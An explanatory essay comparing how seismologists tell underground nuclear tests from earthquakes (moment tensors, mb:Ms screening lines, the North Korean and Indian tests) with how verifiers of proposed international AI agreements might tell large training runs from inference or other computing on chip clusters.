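# Telling explosions from earthquakes, and telling AI training from other computing

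## Identifying a nuclear test and identifying an AI training run

Seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but they also record earthquakes, mine blasts and rock failures in tunnels. Whoever monitors a ban on nuclear testing therefore has to work out whether a given tremor was a bomb. In the past few years, researchers who want enforceable limits on artificial intelligence have begun to ask similarly whether a cluster of chips is training a large model or doing something else, such as running a finished model for customers, simulating a physical system or mining cryptocurrency. Neither monitor can look at the source directly, because the bomb went off under hundreds of metres of rock and the cluster's owner has commercial or military reasons to keep code and data secret. Both have to work back from physical side effects, which are ground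 motion for a nuclear test and power use, heat, network traffic and chip readings for a computer cluster.

### Detection and discrimination

Detection means noticing that something happened. Discrimination, which seismologists also call identification, means deciding what kind of source produced a detected signal. A dispute from early 2026 shows the difference. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February a US State Department official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that China called the charge groundless. Nobody disputed that seismic events had occurred. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, confirmed two very small ones that day, 12 seconds apart, but said that these data alone did not allow a confident assessment of the cause. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details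 on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reported that a US assistant secretary of state put the size at about magnitude 2.75 and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a pattern in the same morning's signal that explosions produce. Earthquakes sometimes produce it too, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

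Experts who met in Geneva in 1958 recognised that seismology might be the only way to detect and identify underground explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions of any size, did not open for signature until 1996. According to *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009), the main technical obstacle to a treaty during those 38 years was finding reliable ways to distinguish explosions from the many thousands of earthquakes that occur each year.

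With computers, detection means finding the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, and judge that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type for AI work. Analysts recognise such a building mostly by its cooling equipment, which shows that a great deal of computing goes on inside but not what kind. Inspectors would have more time than seismologists, because a large training run lasts for weeks, while a tremor is over in minutes and can't be repeated. They would also know where to find most large clusters, because under an agreement the owners would have declared the addresses.

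### Waves, magnitudes and the number of earthquakes

A seismic source sends out several kinds of wave. P waves compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shear the rock from side to side and arrive later. Both are called body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Rayleigh waves travel along the surface and are slower still. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, while an earthquake slips along a fault, so the two divide their energy differently among these waves. Nearly every seismic discriminant (a measured quantity that tends to differ between explosions and earthquakes) relies on this difference.

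Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of an event. Its general form is

magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + C,

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion at a station, T is the period of the wave, and C corrects for the distance the wave has travelled and, for body waves, the depth of the source. One step up the scale means ten times the amplitude at the same period. Seismologists measure the body-wave magnitude, mb, from P waves with a period of about one second, and the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from Rayleigh waves with a period of about 20 seconds. A single event therefore has both an mb and an Ms, and they need not agree.

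Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter in a 1988 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a formula that the seismologist Frode Ringdal fitted to ten years of global data:

log₁₀ N = 7.47 − 0.9 mb,

where N is the number of earthquakes a year at or above a given mb. At mb 4 the formula yields about 7,400 earthquakes, at mb 3.5 about 21,000 and at mb 3 about 59,000. Bowers and Selby use nearly the same figures, and add a few hundred mining explosions a year at mb 3 or above. Every full unit by which a monitor lowers the threshold multiplies the earthquakes to be sorted by about eight.

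The extra events are also harder to sort because their signals are weaker against the background noise. Mine blasts and rockbursts (sudden failures of rock around a mine tunnel), which are rare among large events, are common among small ones, and a country that wanted to hide a test would try to make it look small. In 1988, *Identifying Seismic Events* described the problem as solved above a certain magnitude. The debate since then has been about how far down the magnitude scale the solution works.

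### The monitoring network

The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations when complete, and 170 of them are seismic. The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and the 120 auxiliary ones send it on request. The other stations detect sound in the oceans (11) and very low-frequency sound in the air (60), or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases (80). By the end of 2025, 293 stations had passed certification, including 45 primary and 110 auxiliary seismic stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

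The stations send their data to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software there searches the records for signals, groups signals that seem to come from the same event, and estimates the event's time, location, depth and size. Analysts then review the results and issue a bulletin. For events of mb 3.5 and above, the IDC also carries out experimental screening, which sets aside events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. The IDC does not declare the remaining events to be explosions. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), its task is to "support the verification responsibilities of States", and the states draw their own conclusions.

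On most of the world's continental land, at least three primary stations can detect an event below mb 3.5 90 percent of the time. For methods that rely on stations more than about 3,000 km away, Bowers and Selby put the identification threshold roughly half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold. By Ringdal's formula, about 13,500 earthquakes a year fall in the half unit between mb 3.5 and mb 4. Nearer stations can narrow the gap if a judgement based on one or two of them is trustworthy. NORSAR worried about whether it was in the case of the 2020 event.

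Even a perfect seismic method could not, by itself, tell a single nuclear explosion from a single chemical one, since both are sudden, compact releases of pressure. Proof that a blast was nuclear has to come from radioactive debris or gas, an on-site inspection, or intelligence that a state chooses to share. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more of the 44 states on a fixed list to ratify it. Because the two kinds of explosion are so similar, chemical charges can stand in for nuclear ones in experiments. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a chemical charge underground, with the stated aim of improving detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

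### What a cluster of AI chips may be doing

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A GPU cluster is a group of GPUs, from a handful to tens of thousands, joined by a fast network so they can share one job. Companies that build AI models use GPUs or similar chips for nearly all their work, but the same hardware is also useful to other customers.

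A model consists largely of numerical weights, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts. The cluster runs a batch of data through the model to get an output (the forward pass), compares the output with the desired one, and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change (the backward pass). It then updates the weights and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. When the job is spread across many chips, they must also exchange results at every step to keep their weights the same. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce answers, needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times the arithmetic of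 running it through the model once.

Scientific computing covers jobs such as simulating the motion of stars under gravity or breaking a signal into its frequencies. Cryptocurrency mining runs a fixed scrambling function on one guess after another until a result meets the currency's rule. Both usually look rather different from AI work. Training and inference are harder to tell apart, because they can use the same model on the same chips, and most of the arithmetic in each is multiplying large matrices.

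### Why limits on training call for discrimination

Nearly all proposed limits count the operations in a training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic on AI chips). Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US government. If an H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its theoretical peak, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 30,000 H100s for a little over three months.

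A reporting duty relies on the developer's honesty unless someone can check the reports. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early and influential attempt to describe how such checks could work. It covers both governments enforcing rules on domestic companies and countries verifying each other's compliance. The terms *prover*, for the party being checked, and *verifier*, for the party checking, come from that line of work. In Shavit's scheme, the prover keeps records of its training, and the verifier tests whether they match what the chips did.

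Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the task in two. A verifier has to confirm that the prover's declared uses of large clusters are accurate, and to rule out undeclared uses, whether in hidden data centres or during unexplained hours at known ones. Telling training from other computing matters most for the unexplained hours, because a prover could say they were spent on inference or weather modelling, and the verifier would need some independent reason to believe it.

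The most restrictive of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while inference on existing models could continue. Chip monitoring under the agreement therefore begins with determining whether a chip is being used for training or inference. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a group of chips that small could pass the lower threshold undetected but could hardly pass the upper one.

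A verifier that could not tell training from inference could still require all computing to be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and value reliable checks on chip activity because they would let permitted work continue. How well a verifier can tell training from inference therefore determines how much ordinary computing an agreement has to sacrifice, and probably whether governments would sign one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would likely be difficult to classify chip activity from physical measurements such as power consumption when the opponent is a well-resourced state. They saw better prospects if the verifier got temporary access to code, which would supply correctly labelled examples.

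### False alarms, missed detections and base rates

Any method that sorts events or computing jobs into two categories can make two types of error. A false alarm is an earthquake labeled an explosion, or an inference job labeled training. A missed detection is an explosion or a training run labeled as something harmless. The term is customary even when the signal was detected but the analyst misread it. How far a positive result can be trusted depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all events or jobs that are of the kind sought.

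Take 10,000 computing jobs, of which 10 are forbidden training runs, a base rate of 0.1 percent. A program catches 90 percent of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 runs, and about 100 innocent jobs along with them, so that only 9 flags in 109, or 8 percent, are correct. In general, with base rate b, missed-detection rate m and false-alarm rate f,

share of flags that are correct = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

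If the program missed nothing, the share would rise only to 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent. Seismologists have the same problem. A 1 percent false-alarm rate on 20,000 earthquakes a year would flag 200 of them as suspicious, while North Korea announced only six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

A monitor can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more missed cases, or the reverse, by moving the threshold for raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less, and a company that rents out chips to prefer the opposite, since each false alarm wrongly flags a paying customer. Both need to know the error rates to set the threshold sensibly, and those rates come from past cases of known type.

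How far the experience of seismic monitoring applies to computing depends on three things. The first is the stock of known cases, meaning recorded explosions and earthquakes in seismology and labelled jobs in computing. The second is how much the monitored party can change its own signature, and the third is what a classifier's score can prove when someone has to act on it.

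## Why explosions and earthquakes radiate different waves

Seismologists start from idealised models to work out how explosions and earthquakes divide their energy among the different waves. They treat an explosion as a sphere that suddenly expands, and an earthquake as a flat fault whose two sides jerk in opposite directions. These models predict clear differences in the waves. Real earthquakes fit their model fairly well, but real explosions often don't, and seismologists have been trying to explain why since the early 1960s.

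### What the ideal sources send out

An expanding sphere first pushes the rock around it outward in every direction, so the first P wave to reach any seismometer should be a push away from the source, which lifts the ground at a distant station. On a fault, the moving blocks compress the rock ahead of them and stretch the rock behind. Stations in two of the four quarters around the fault therefore record a push first, and those in the other two record a pull.

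An expanding sphere moves rock only along lines through its centre, so it produces no S waves. Fault slip is a shearing motion and radiates most of its energy as S waves.

Explosions and earthquakes also make different surface waves. The two main kinds are Rayleigh waves, which move the ground up and down and back and forth along their path, and Love waves, which move it from side to side across their path. A buried explosion makes Rayleigh waves, equally in every direction, because its P waves strike the ground surface from below. It should make no Love waves, because an evenly expanding sphere pushes the ground outward without moving it sideways. An earthquake normally makes both kinds, strongly in some directions and weakly in others.

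### The moment tensor

A moment tensor expresses these descriptions as a 3-by-3 matrix, M, whose entries each give the strength of a pair of opposed forces at the source. Each diagonal entry represents two forces that push apart or pull together along one axis. The forces in an off-diagonal pair act along one axis but are offset along another, so that pair alone would make the rock spin. Since the source as a whole does not spin, a second pair always balances the first, which makes the matrix symmetric, with six independent numbers. Slip on a fault corresponds to one balanced set of two pairs, which is why seismologists call the ideal earthquake a double couple.

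With axes pointing north, east and down, an explosion of unit strength and a vertical fault with horizontal slip look like this:

```
 explosion         fault slip
[ 1  0  0 ]       [ 0  1  0 ]
[ 0  1  0 ]       [ 1  0  0 ]
[ 0  0  1 ]       [ 0  0  0 ]
```

The waves that leave in a given direction depend on the product Mn, where M is the matrix and n is the direction, written as three numbers whose squares add up to one. The part of Mn that points along n drives the P wave, and the part at right angles to n drives the S wave. For the explosion, Mn always equals n, so the explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces no S wave. For the fault, Mn equals n towards the northeast (a push) and −n towards the northwest (a pull). When n points due north, Mn points due east, so a station to the north would get an S wave and no P wave.

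A wave's amplitude is also inversely proportional to the cube of its speed. P waves in typical rock travel about 1.7 times as fast as S waves, and 1.7 cubed is about 5, so the strongest P waves from a fault should be roughly a fifth as large as the strongest S waves. *Identifying Seismic Events* also gives about 20 percent.

Most real sources are mixtures. The average of the three diagonal entries is the isotropic part, which represents a change of volume:

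M_iso = (M₁₁ + M₂₂ + M₃₃) / 3.

Subtracting M_iso from each diagonal entry leaves the deviatoric part, which describes a change in the rock's shape but not its volume. Suppose an explosion of strength 2 sets off fault slip of strength 1. The combined matrix has 2 in each diagonal entry and 1 in the two entries where the fault matrix has 1. M_iso is therefore (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2, and subtracting it from the diagonal leaves the fault matrix.

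The remainder isn't always a pure double couple. Seismologists usually assign the excess to a compensated linear vector dipole, or CLVD, which squeezes rock along one axis and lets it bulge along the other two, or the reverse. A matrix with 1, 1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere represents a CLVD. The split between double couple and CLVD is partly a convention, since two double couples can produce the same deviatoric matrix.

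### Corner frequency and the Mueller-Murphy model

Explosions and earthquakes also act over different lengths of time. Waves with periods much longer than the source's duration come out at full strength, because on that timescale the whole source acts at once. At shorter periods, waves from the early and late parts of the motion partly cancel. A graph of signal strength against frequency is therefore flat up to a bend, called the corner frequency, and falls beyond it. For a steady pulse lasting T seconds, the corner lies near 1/(πT).

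To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a fault patch 500 metres in radius breaks outward from its centre at 2.5 kilometres a second. The break takes 0.2 seconds, which puts the corner at about 1.6 Hz (cycles per second). An explosion's pressure pulse that crosses 200 metres of rock at 5 kilometres a second lasts 0.04 seconds, which puts its corner near 8 Hz. If the two sources are equally strong at low frequencies, the explosion will be stronger at 5 or 10 Hz. There are exceptions to this rule. *Identifying Seismic Events* describes one from the western United States, where small earthquakes produced more energy at 6 to 8 Hz than small Nevada nuclear tests of similar magnitude. Seismologists found that difference in the data before they had a theory for it.

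Mueller and Murphy published the standard model of the explosion source in 1971. Close to the bomb, the rock vaporises, melts and cracks, and ordinary wave theory does not apply. The model leaves out this zone and applies a pressure pulse to the inside of a larger sphere, at the distance where the rock begins to spring back elastically. A bigger bomb has a bigger sphere and so a lower corner frequency. The size of the signal depends on the yield, the rock and the depth of burial, and an investigator looking at a foreign test may not know the rock or the depth.

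Bowers and Selby judge that the model explains, to a first approximation, how mb grows with yield. The model also predicts that mb and Ms grow with yield in the same way, but the International Data Centre assumed that they grow differently when it drew its experimental screening line for comparing the two magnitudes. An analysis of many explosions could establish only the low-frequency level of the source and its corner frequency, so the evidence for the model's finer details is weaker.

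### Love waves and the Indian test of 1998

Early researchers hoped to identify explosions by their lack of Love waves. By the early 1960s they had found that some explosions generated strong Love waves and strong horizontal S waves, which discredited the method. According to *Identifying Seismic Events*, seismologists afterwards gave little weight to any discriminant based only on theory until it had passed strict tests on real data. Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 also generated strong Love waves, which were larger than its Rayleigh waves at stations in Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

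India's test of 11 May 1998 departed from the theory in another way, because its Rayleigh waves had the opposite polarity from the one an explosion should produce. The ground went down where it should have gone up. India announced that it had set off three devices at once, with yields of 43, 12 and less than 1 kiloton. Researchers first found the reversal by modelling the surface waves at one station in Pakistan and one in India, and later work found it at every station that recorded the waves. Bowers and Selby cite a study of 71 presumed Soviet tests at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, of which only four had reversed Rayleigh waves in all directions. The smallest of those four had an mb of 5.29, compared with 5.0 for the Indian test.

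The usual explanation is tectonic release. Rock in the Earth's crust is already under stress, and an explosion that shatters some of it releases part of that stress, much as a small earthquake would. The double couple from this release produces its own Love and Rayleigh waves, which mix with the explosion's waves. If the release resembles a thrust fault, in which horizontal squeezing pushes one block up over another, its horizontal forces point inward, while the explosion's point outward. A strong enough release can then reverse the polarity of the Rayleigh waves in every direction.

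Ford, Dreger and Walter (2008), in *Identifying Isotropic Events Using a Regional Moment Tensor Inversion*, found less non-isotropic energy in Nevada explosions from the last years of US testing than earlier studies had found there. They suggest that decades of explosions may have "worn out" the site, which gives a little support to the idea that each test used up some of the stored stress. But the waves alone can't confirm this explanation, because similar anomalies could also come from cracking and block movement along old lines of weakness, rock that is stronger in one direction than another, or an earthquake triggered on a nearby fault.

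The reversed waves pose a problem for the comparison of mb with Ms, which relies on explosions having weak Rayleigh waves for their size. The Indian test still looked like an explosion by this comparison. But Bowers and Selby see no clear reason why the comparison should work for explosions of any size if stress release can produce larger Rayleigh waves than the explosion itself. Toksöz and Kehrer had proposed an answer in 1972. They took the stress release in Nevada to be horizontal slip on a vertical fault, which strengthens the Rayleigh waves in some directions and weakens them in others, so an average over stations all around the source is about right. A thrust shifts the waves the same way in every direction, so its effect doesn't average out. The release at Shagan River and in India does not seem to have been the Nevada type.

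### Where the S waves come from

The S waves that matter most for identifying small events have frequencies of several hertz, too high for the long-period surface-wave evidence to settle where they come from. Researchers have proposed four main sources for them:

- **Conversion at the surface.** The curved front of the P wave strikes the ground above the explosion and part of it reflects as S. Hills and uneven rock layers add to the effect.
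- **Rg scattering.** Rg is a short-period Rayleigh wave that travels in the top few kilometres of the crust. It is strong near a shallow explosion, and irregularities in the rock can scatter it into S waves.
- **Spall.** The upward shock tears loose the layers of rock nearest the surface, which rise and then slam back down.
- **Cracking.** Rock breaks and slides in the zone around the detonation point.

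Corner frequencies can help distinguish among these explanations. An S wave that began as a P wave should keep the P wave's corner frequency. In the studies that Bowers and Selby review, the S waves from explosions had clearly lower corner frequencies than the P waves, which counts against conversion as the main cause. Other observations and modelling had reduced the estimated importance of Rg scattering.

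The seismologist Mark Fisk conjectured in 2006 that, for explosions in hard rock, the S spectrum has the same shape as the Mueller-Murphy P spectrum, but with the corner frequency multiplied by the ratio of S speed to P speed. If the P corner is at 4 Hz and P waves travel 1.7 times as fast as S waves, the S corner is at about 2.3 Hz. Beyond their corners, both spectra fall roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so well above 4 Hz the P-to-S ratio is about three times (1.7²) its value at low frequencies. This would help explain why P-to-S ratios separate explosions from earthquakes above about 2 Hz but do poorly below that. Fisk found the same scaling for explosions in tunnels and shafts and at different depths. Spall ought to vary with those conditions, so it is an unlikely cause of the scaling.

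That leaves a source at or very near the explosion. In *Seismic Event Discrimination Using Two-Dimensional Grids of Regional P/S Spectral Ratios*, Fisk, Taylor and colleagues mention damage to the rock as a possible cause of the difference in corners, and they too leave it for further study. They also found that P-to-S methods were much less consistent for explosions in porous rock, such as that at the Nevada site, than for those in granite.

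In 2009 Bowers and Selby concluded that the physical cause of explosion S waves "remains poorly understood" and that the theoretical basis of the magnitude comparison was unresolved. Both of the main discriminants were therefore based on observation rather than theory. This matters most for a test in an unfamiliar place, because without a working theory nobody can calculate how to adjust a rule learned at a few test sites for different rock.

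Xu, Ni and colleagues later computed synthetic seismograms for the North Korean tests, adding different amounts of CLVD and double couple to the explosion. More CLVD lowered Ms, while the double couple made a negligible difference. They argue that the large sixth test, in 2017, damaged a lot of rock and so had a strong CLVD component, while the five smaller tests did not. If they are right, an explosion's Rayleigh waves are weak partly because the explosion damages rock, which would explain why small tests can look like earthquakes when mb is compared with Ms. Their account is based on models of one test site, and it gives stored stress a much smaller role than the usual interpretation of the Indian test does.

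### Screening events by their moment tensors

Analysts can also estimate the whole moment tensor instead of using single ratios. They first use a model of the local rock layers to compute the seismogram that each elementary set of forces would produce at each station. The real seismogram should be a weighted sum of these, and a least-squares fit finds the weights, which are the six numbers of the tensor. The method uses waves with periods of roughly 10 to 50 seconds. Their wavelengths are tens of kilometres or more, so small irregularities in the rock have little effect on them.

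Ford and colleagues did this for 17 Nevada nuclear tests, 12 earthquakes and 3 collapses of mines or cavities. They measured the isotropic share as

k = M_iso / (|M_iso| + |m|),

where m is the largest principal value of the deviatoric part, meaning the largest diagonal entry left, ignoring sign, after turning the axes until all off-diagonal entries vanish. A pure explosion has k = 1, a pure double couple 0 and a pure implosion −1. The mixture of explosion and fault slip described earlier has k = 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. All the nuclear tests came out above 0.5, the earthquakes gathered near zero, and the collapses were strongly negative. For one test, HOYA in 1991, the isotropic part made up 70 percent of the total.

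The same study used artificial data to look for conditions in which the method fails. With signals more than five times as strong as the noise, k stayed above 0.5 for a simulated explosion. An error of several kilometres in the assumed depth had little effect. Results became unreliable for explosions shallower than about 300 metres, because forces close to the ground's surface barely excite some of the waves the fit needs. Errors in the model of the rock layers were more worrying. If the analyst did not allow small shifts in arrival times, some wrong models fitted the data very well even though they made the explosion look like an almost pure earthquake. A close fit is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the model against known events in the region.

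A vertical CLVD can also be mistaken for an explosion. With 1, 1 and −2 on the diagonal of its moment tensor, it pushes outward horizontally as an explosion does, and waves that left the source sideways are mostly what nearby stations record. For North Korea's 2009 test, the two models fitted the regional data almost equally well. Directly below the source, however, an explosion pushes outward while a vertical CLVD pulls inward. *Refinement of Regional Distance Seismic Moment Tensor and Uncertainty Analysis* (Dreger, 2014) shows that P waves recorded at distant stations can distinguish the two because they leave the source steeply downward.

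Dreger then scored 877 earthquakes in the Berkeley catalogue from 0 to 1 by how much they resembled explosions. Six scored above 0.5 and 19 above 0.1. Two of seven test explosions, the Indian test of 1998 and a Chinese test of 1996, were not clearly identifiable as explosions. The seven also included Soviet and North Korean nuclear tests. Both unclear cases had reversed Rayleigh waves. They did not look like earthquakes either, so an analyst would have had reason to investigate further.

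Pasyanos and Chiang, in *Full Moment Tensor Solutions of U.S. Underground Nuclear Tests for Event Screening*, extended the method to 130 nuclear tests and 10 chemical explosions at the Nevada site. They placed the events on a diagram called the lune. To plot a source, one takes the three principal values of its full tensor, sorts them by size and scales them to a common length, which gives a point on a sphere. The sorting confines all points to one crescent-shaped slice. A pure explosion sits at the north pole, an implosion at the south pole and a double couple in the middle of the equator. With principal values λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the latitude follows from

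sin(latitude) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / √[3(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²)].

The explosion mixed with fault slip has principal values 3, 2 and 1 and plots at 68 degrees north. Pasyanos and Chiang found that screening events by their moment tensors robustly separated explosions from earthquakes.

The lune leaves out the orientation of the source. To keep it, Ford, Kraft and Ichinose (2020) scaled all six numbers of the tensor to unit length, which makes each event a point on a sphere in six dimensions. They measured the angle between a new event and the average explosion, and screened out events for which it was too large. Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge improved on this in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere* (2024). Explosions and earthquakes form stretched clusters on the sphere, and a round boundary fits neither well, so they fitted elliptical clusters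 instead. They then used a Bayesian classifier to calculate which cluster a new event more probably belonged to.

The classifier correctly identified 99 percent of explosions and 98 percent of earthquakes among events from the western United States. The 2 explosions it missed, out of 140, were a nuclear test called Crowdie in 1983 and a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in 2018. It also identified all six North Korean tests. The Royal Astronomical Society's *End of nuclear secrecy?* gives the previous success rate as 82 percent.

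The North Korean result is encouraging because those tests took place far from the events in the main catalogue, but there were only six of them. *Full Moment Tensor and Source Characteristic of Remote Nuclear Explosions*, a conference abstract, also reports isotropic solutions for old Chinese tests at Lop Nor, with much smaller uncertainties once the researchers used a model of the rock in western China. For routine screening, the 2 percent error rate on earthquakes is a bigger concern, because it would produce about 400 false alarms a year above mb 3.5. The records of many small earthquakes are also too poor to yield a reliable tensor. In Eos' *A valley with many craters*, Hoggard says that "no single method has been completely successful" and that the aim is to have several.

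## Body-wave against surface-wave magnitude, and source depth

Moment tensors require good records and a model of the local rock, and analysts often have neither for a small event. An older test needs only the body-wave magnitude (mb) and the surface-wave magnitude (Ms). In the 1960s, seismologists noticed that underground explosions generally made weaker Rayleigh waves than earthquakes whose P waves were equally strong. Since then, analysts have treated a low Ms for a given mb as a sign of a possible explosion.

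An earthquake makes larger Rayleigh waves than an explosion of the same mb, partly because it usually lasts longer. The longer duration weakens its one-second P waves but not its 20-second Rayleigh waves, so it has to be a stronger source overall to reach the same mb. Fault slip also puts most of its energy into S waves, which is another reason an earthquake with equal P waves must be stronger. *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant* (Woods, Kedar and Helmberger, 1993) describes explosions as significantly richer in short-period energy.

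### Measuring the two magnitudes

To find mb, software filters a station's record of vertical ground motion, reads the amplitude and period near the start of the P wave, and applies the general magnitude formula, which corrects for distance and depth. The IDC keeps frequencies between 0.8 and 4.5 Hz and uses stations 20 to 105 degrees away (roughly 2,200 to 11,700 km), according to *mb_IDC*, a page of the SeisComP seismological software documentation. It reads the largest amplitude in the first 5.5 seconds. *Chinese National Network Magnitudes, Their Relation to NEIC Magnitudes* describes an earthquake whose largest P waves arrived minutes after the first ones, too late for this window. Measuring those later waves would have given an mb of 7.5, 1.8 units above the IDC's figure.

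For Ms, many agencies use the *IASPEI formula*, named after the international association of seismologists that adopted it:

Ms = log₁₀(A/T) + 1.66 log₁₀ D + 3.3.

Here A is the vertical ground motion in micrometres, T is its period, between 18 and 22 seconds, and D is the distance in degrees, from 20 to 160. If the ground 30 degrees away moves by 0.1 micrometres with a period of 20 seconds, Ms is −2.30 + 2.45 + 3.3, or 3.45. An event of Ms 2.83 would move the same ground by about 0.024 micrometres.

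Analysts then average the station magnitudes. For discrimination they treat every source as if it were at the surface, because both magnitudes depend on depth and an explosion has to be shallow. For a small event, a plain average is too high because the stations where the wave was weakest don't detect it and are left out. Maximum-likelihood methods correct for this by treating each missed detection as evidence that the wave at that station was below the noise. Bowers and Selby cite simulations in which the bias became negligible only above about mb 4.5 for the treaty's primary network, which was still incomplete at the time.

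### The early screening line

The IDC's first experimental rule was a straight line on a graph of Ms against mb:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2.

Analysts could screen out events above the line as natural and kept the rest on the list. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* describes a trial of the early screening rules on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997. To allow for measurement error, the rules required an event to clear the threshold at a chosen level of confidence.

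The line's designers took their explosion magnitudes from the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC), which had measured many tests. For earthquakes, the IDC's mb was on average 0.4 lower than the NEIC's and its Ms 0.1 lower, so the designers shifted the explosions by the same amounts. Later studies found almost no difference between the two centres' mb values for explosions. With a slope of 1.25, an unneeded shift of 0.4 in mb raises the line by 0.5 in Ms. The mistake would have made the rule more cautious, since a higher line leaves more events below it.

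Bowers and Selby give magnitudes for four events that test the rule:

| Event | mb | Ms | Ms on the early line | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian test, 11 May 1998 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.05 | 0.75 below |
| Pakistani test, 28 May 1998 | 4.9 | 3.44 to 3.6 | 3.93 | 0.33 to 0.49 below |
| Lop Nor earthquake, 13 March 2003 | 4.3 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 0.45 above |
| North Korean test, 9 October 2006 | 3.94 | 2.83 | 2.73 | 0.10 above |

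India's test is clearly suspicious, because its Rayleigh waves were less than a fifth of the size needed to put it on the line. Pakistan's is less clear, because it falls between the historical explosions and the earthquakes of Europe and Asia. It looks more like an earthquake than nearly all the explosions that the designers used to draw the line. The Lop Nor event happened near China's nuclear test site and had P waves like an explosion's, but its Ms puts it with the earthquakes.

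The North Korean result is the worrying one, because a monitor who trusted these magnitudes and this line would have dismissed a real nuclear test as an earthquake. But the margin was small and depended on the choice of mb. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, list the IDC's mb for the test as 4.08, compared with the maximum-likelihood value of 3.94. At 4.08 the line is at 2.90, and the same Ms falls 0.07 below it. The IDC could not have applied the rule in routine operation anyway, because its system detected no Rayleigh waves from the event and so it had no Ms.

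### The revised line and the later North Korean tests

Ms was large relative to mb in North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009, and this prompted a review of the rule. Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers published the result in 2012. They compared 409 past explosions and proposed a new line, which Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test*, report as

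Ms = mb − 0.64.

The *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* traces the magnitudes to studies of American, Soviet, French, Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests.

The important change is the slope. A slope of 1 means that mb and Ms increase by equal amounts as explosions get bigger, as the Mueller-Murphy model predicts. If that is right, the early line would inevitably fail for small explosions. When mb falls by 1, an explosion's Ms also falls by 1 but the line falls by 1.25, so the explosion eventually ends up above it. The 2006 test had an Ms 1.11 below its mb. An explosion with that gap crosses the early line at mb 4.36, because 1.25 × 4.36 − 2.2 and 4.36 − 1.11 both equal 3.25.

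The Indian test falls 1.06 below the revised line, the Pakistani test 0.66 to 0.82 below and the 2006 North Korean test 0.47 below, so all three stay on the list. The Lop Nor earthquake now stays on it too, by 0.03. The revised line is 0.56 higher than the old one at mb 4, and the two meet at about mb 6.2, so it keeps more small earthquakes on the list along with the small explosions.

The IDC measured both magnitudes for North Korea's five later tests, and Kitov and colleagues list the values:

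| Test | mb | Ms | Distance from early line | Distance from revised line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | 0.12 above | 0.31 below |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | on the line | 0.33 below |
| January 2016 | 4.81 | 3.92 | 0.11 above | 0.25 below |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | 0.01 above | 0.28 below |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 0.48 below | 0.52 below |

Only the largest test is clearly suspicious under the early rule, while all five are suspicious under the revised one. The 2009 result only weakly supports the revised rule, because the magnitudes used to develop that rule included the 2009 test. The last four tests took place after the rule was published, so they are a fairer check of it.

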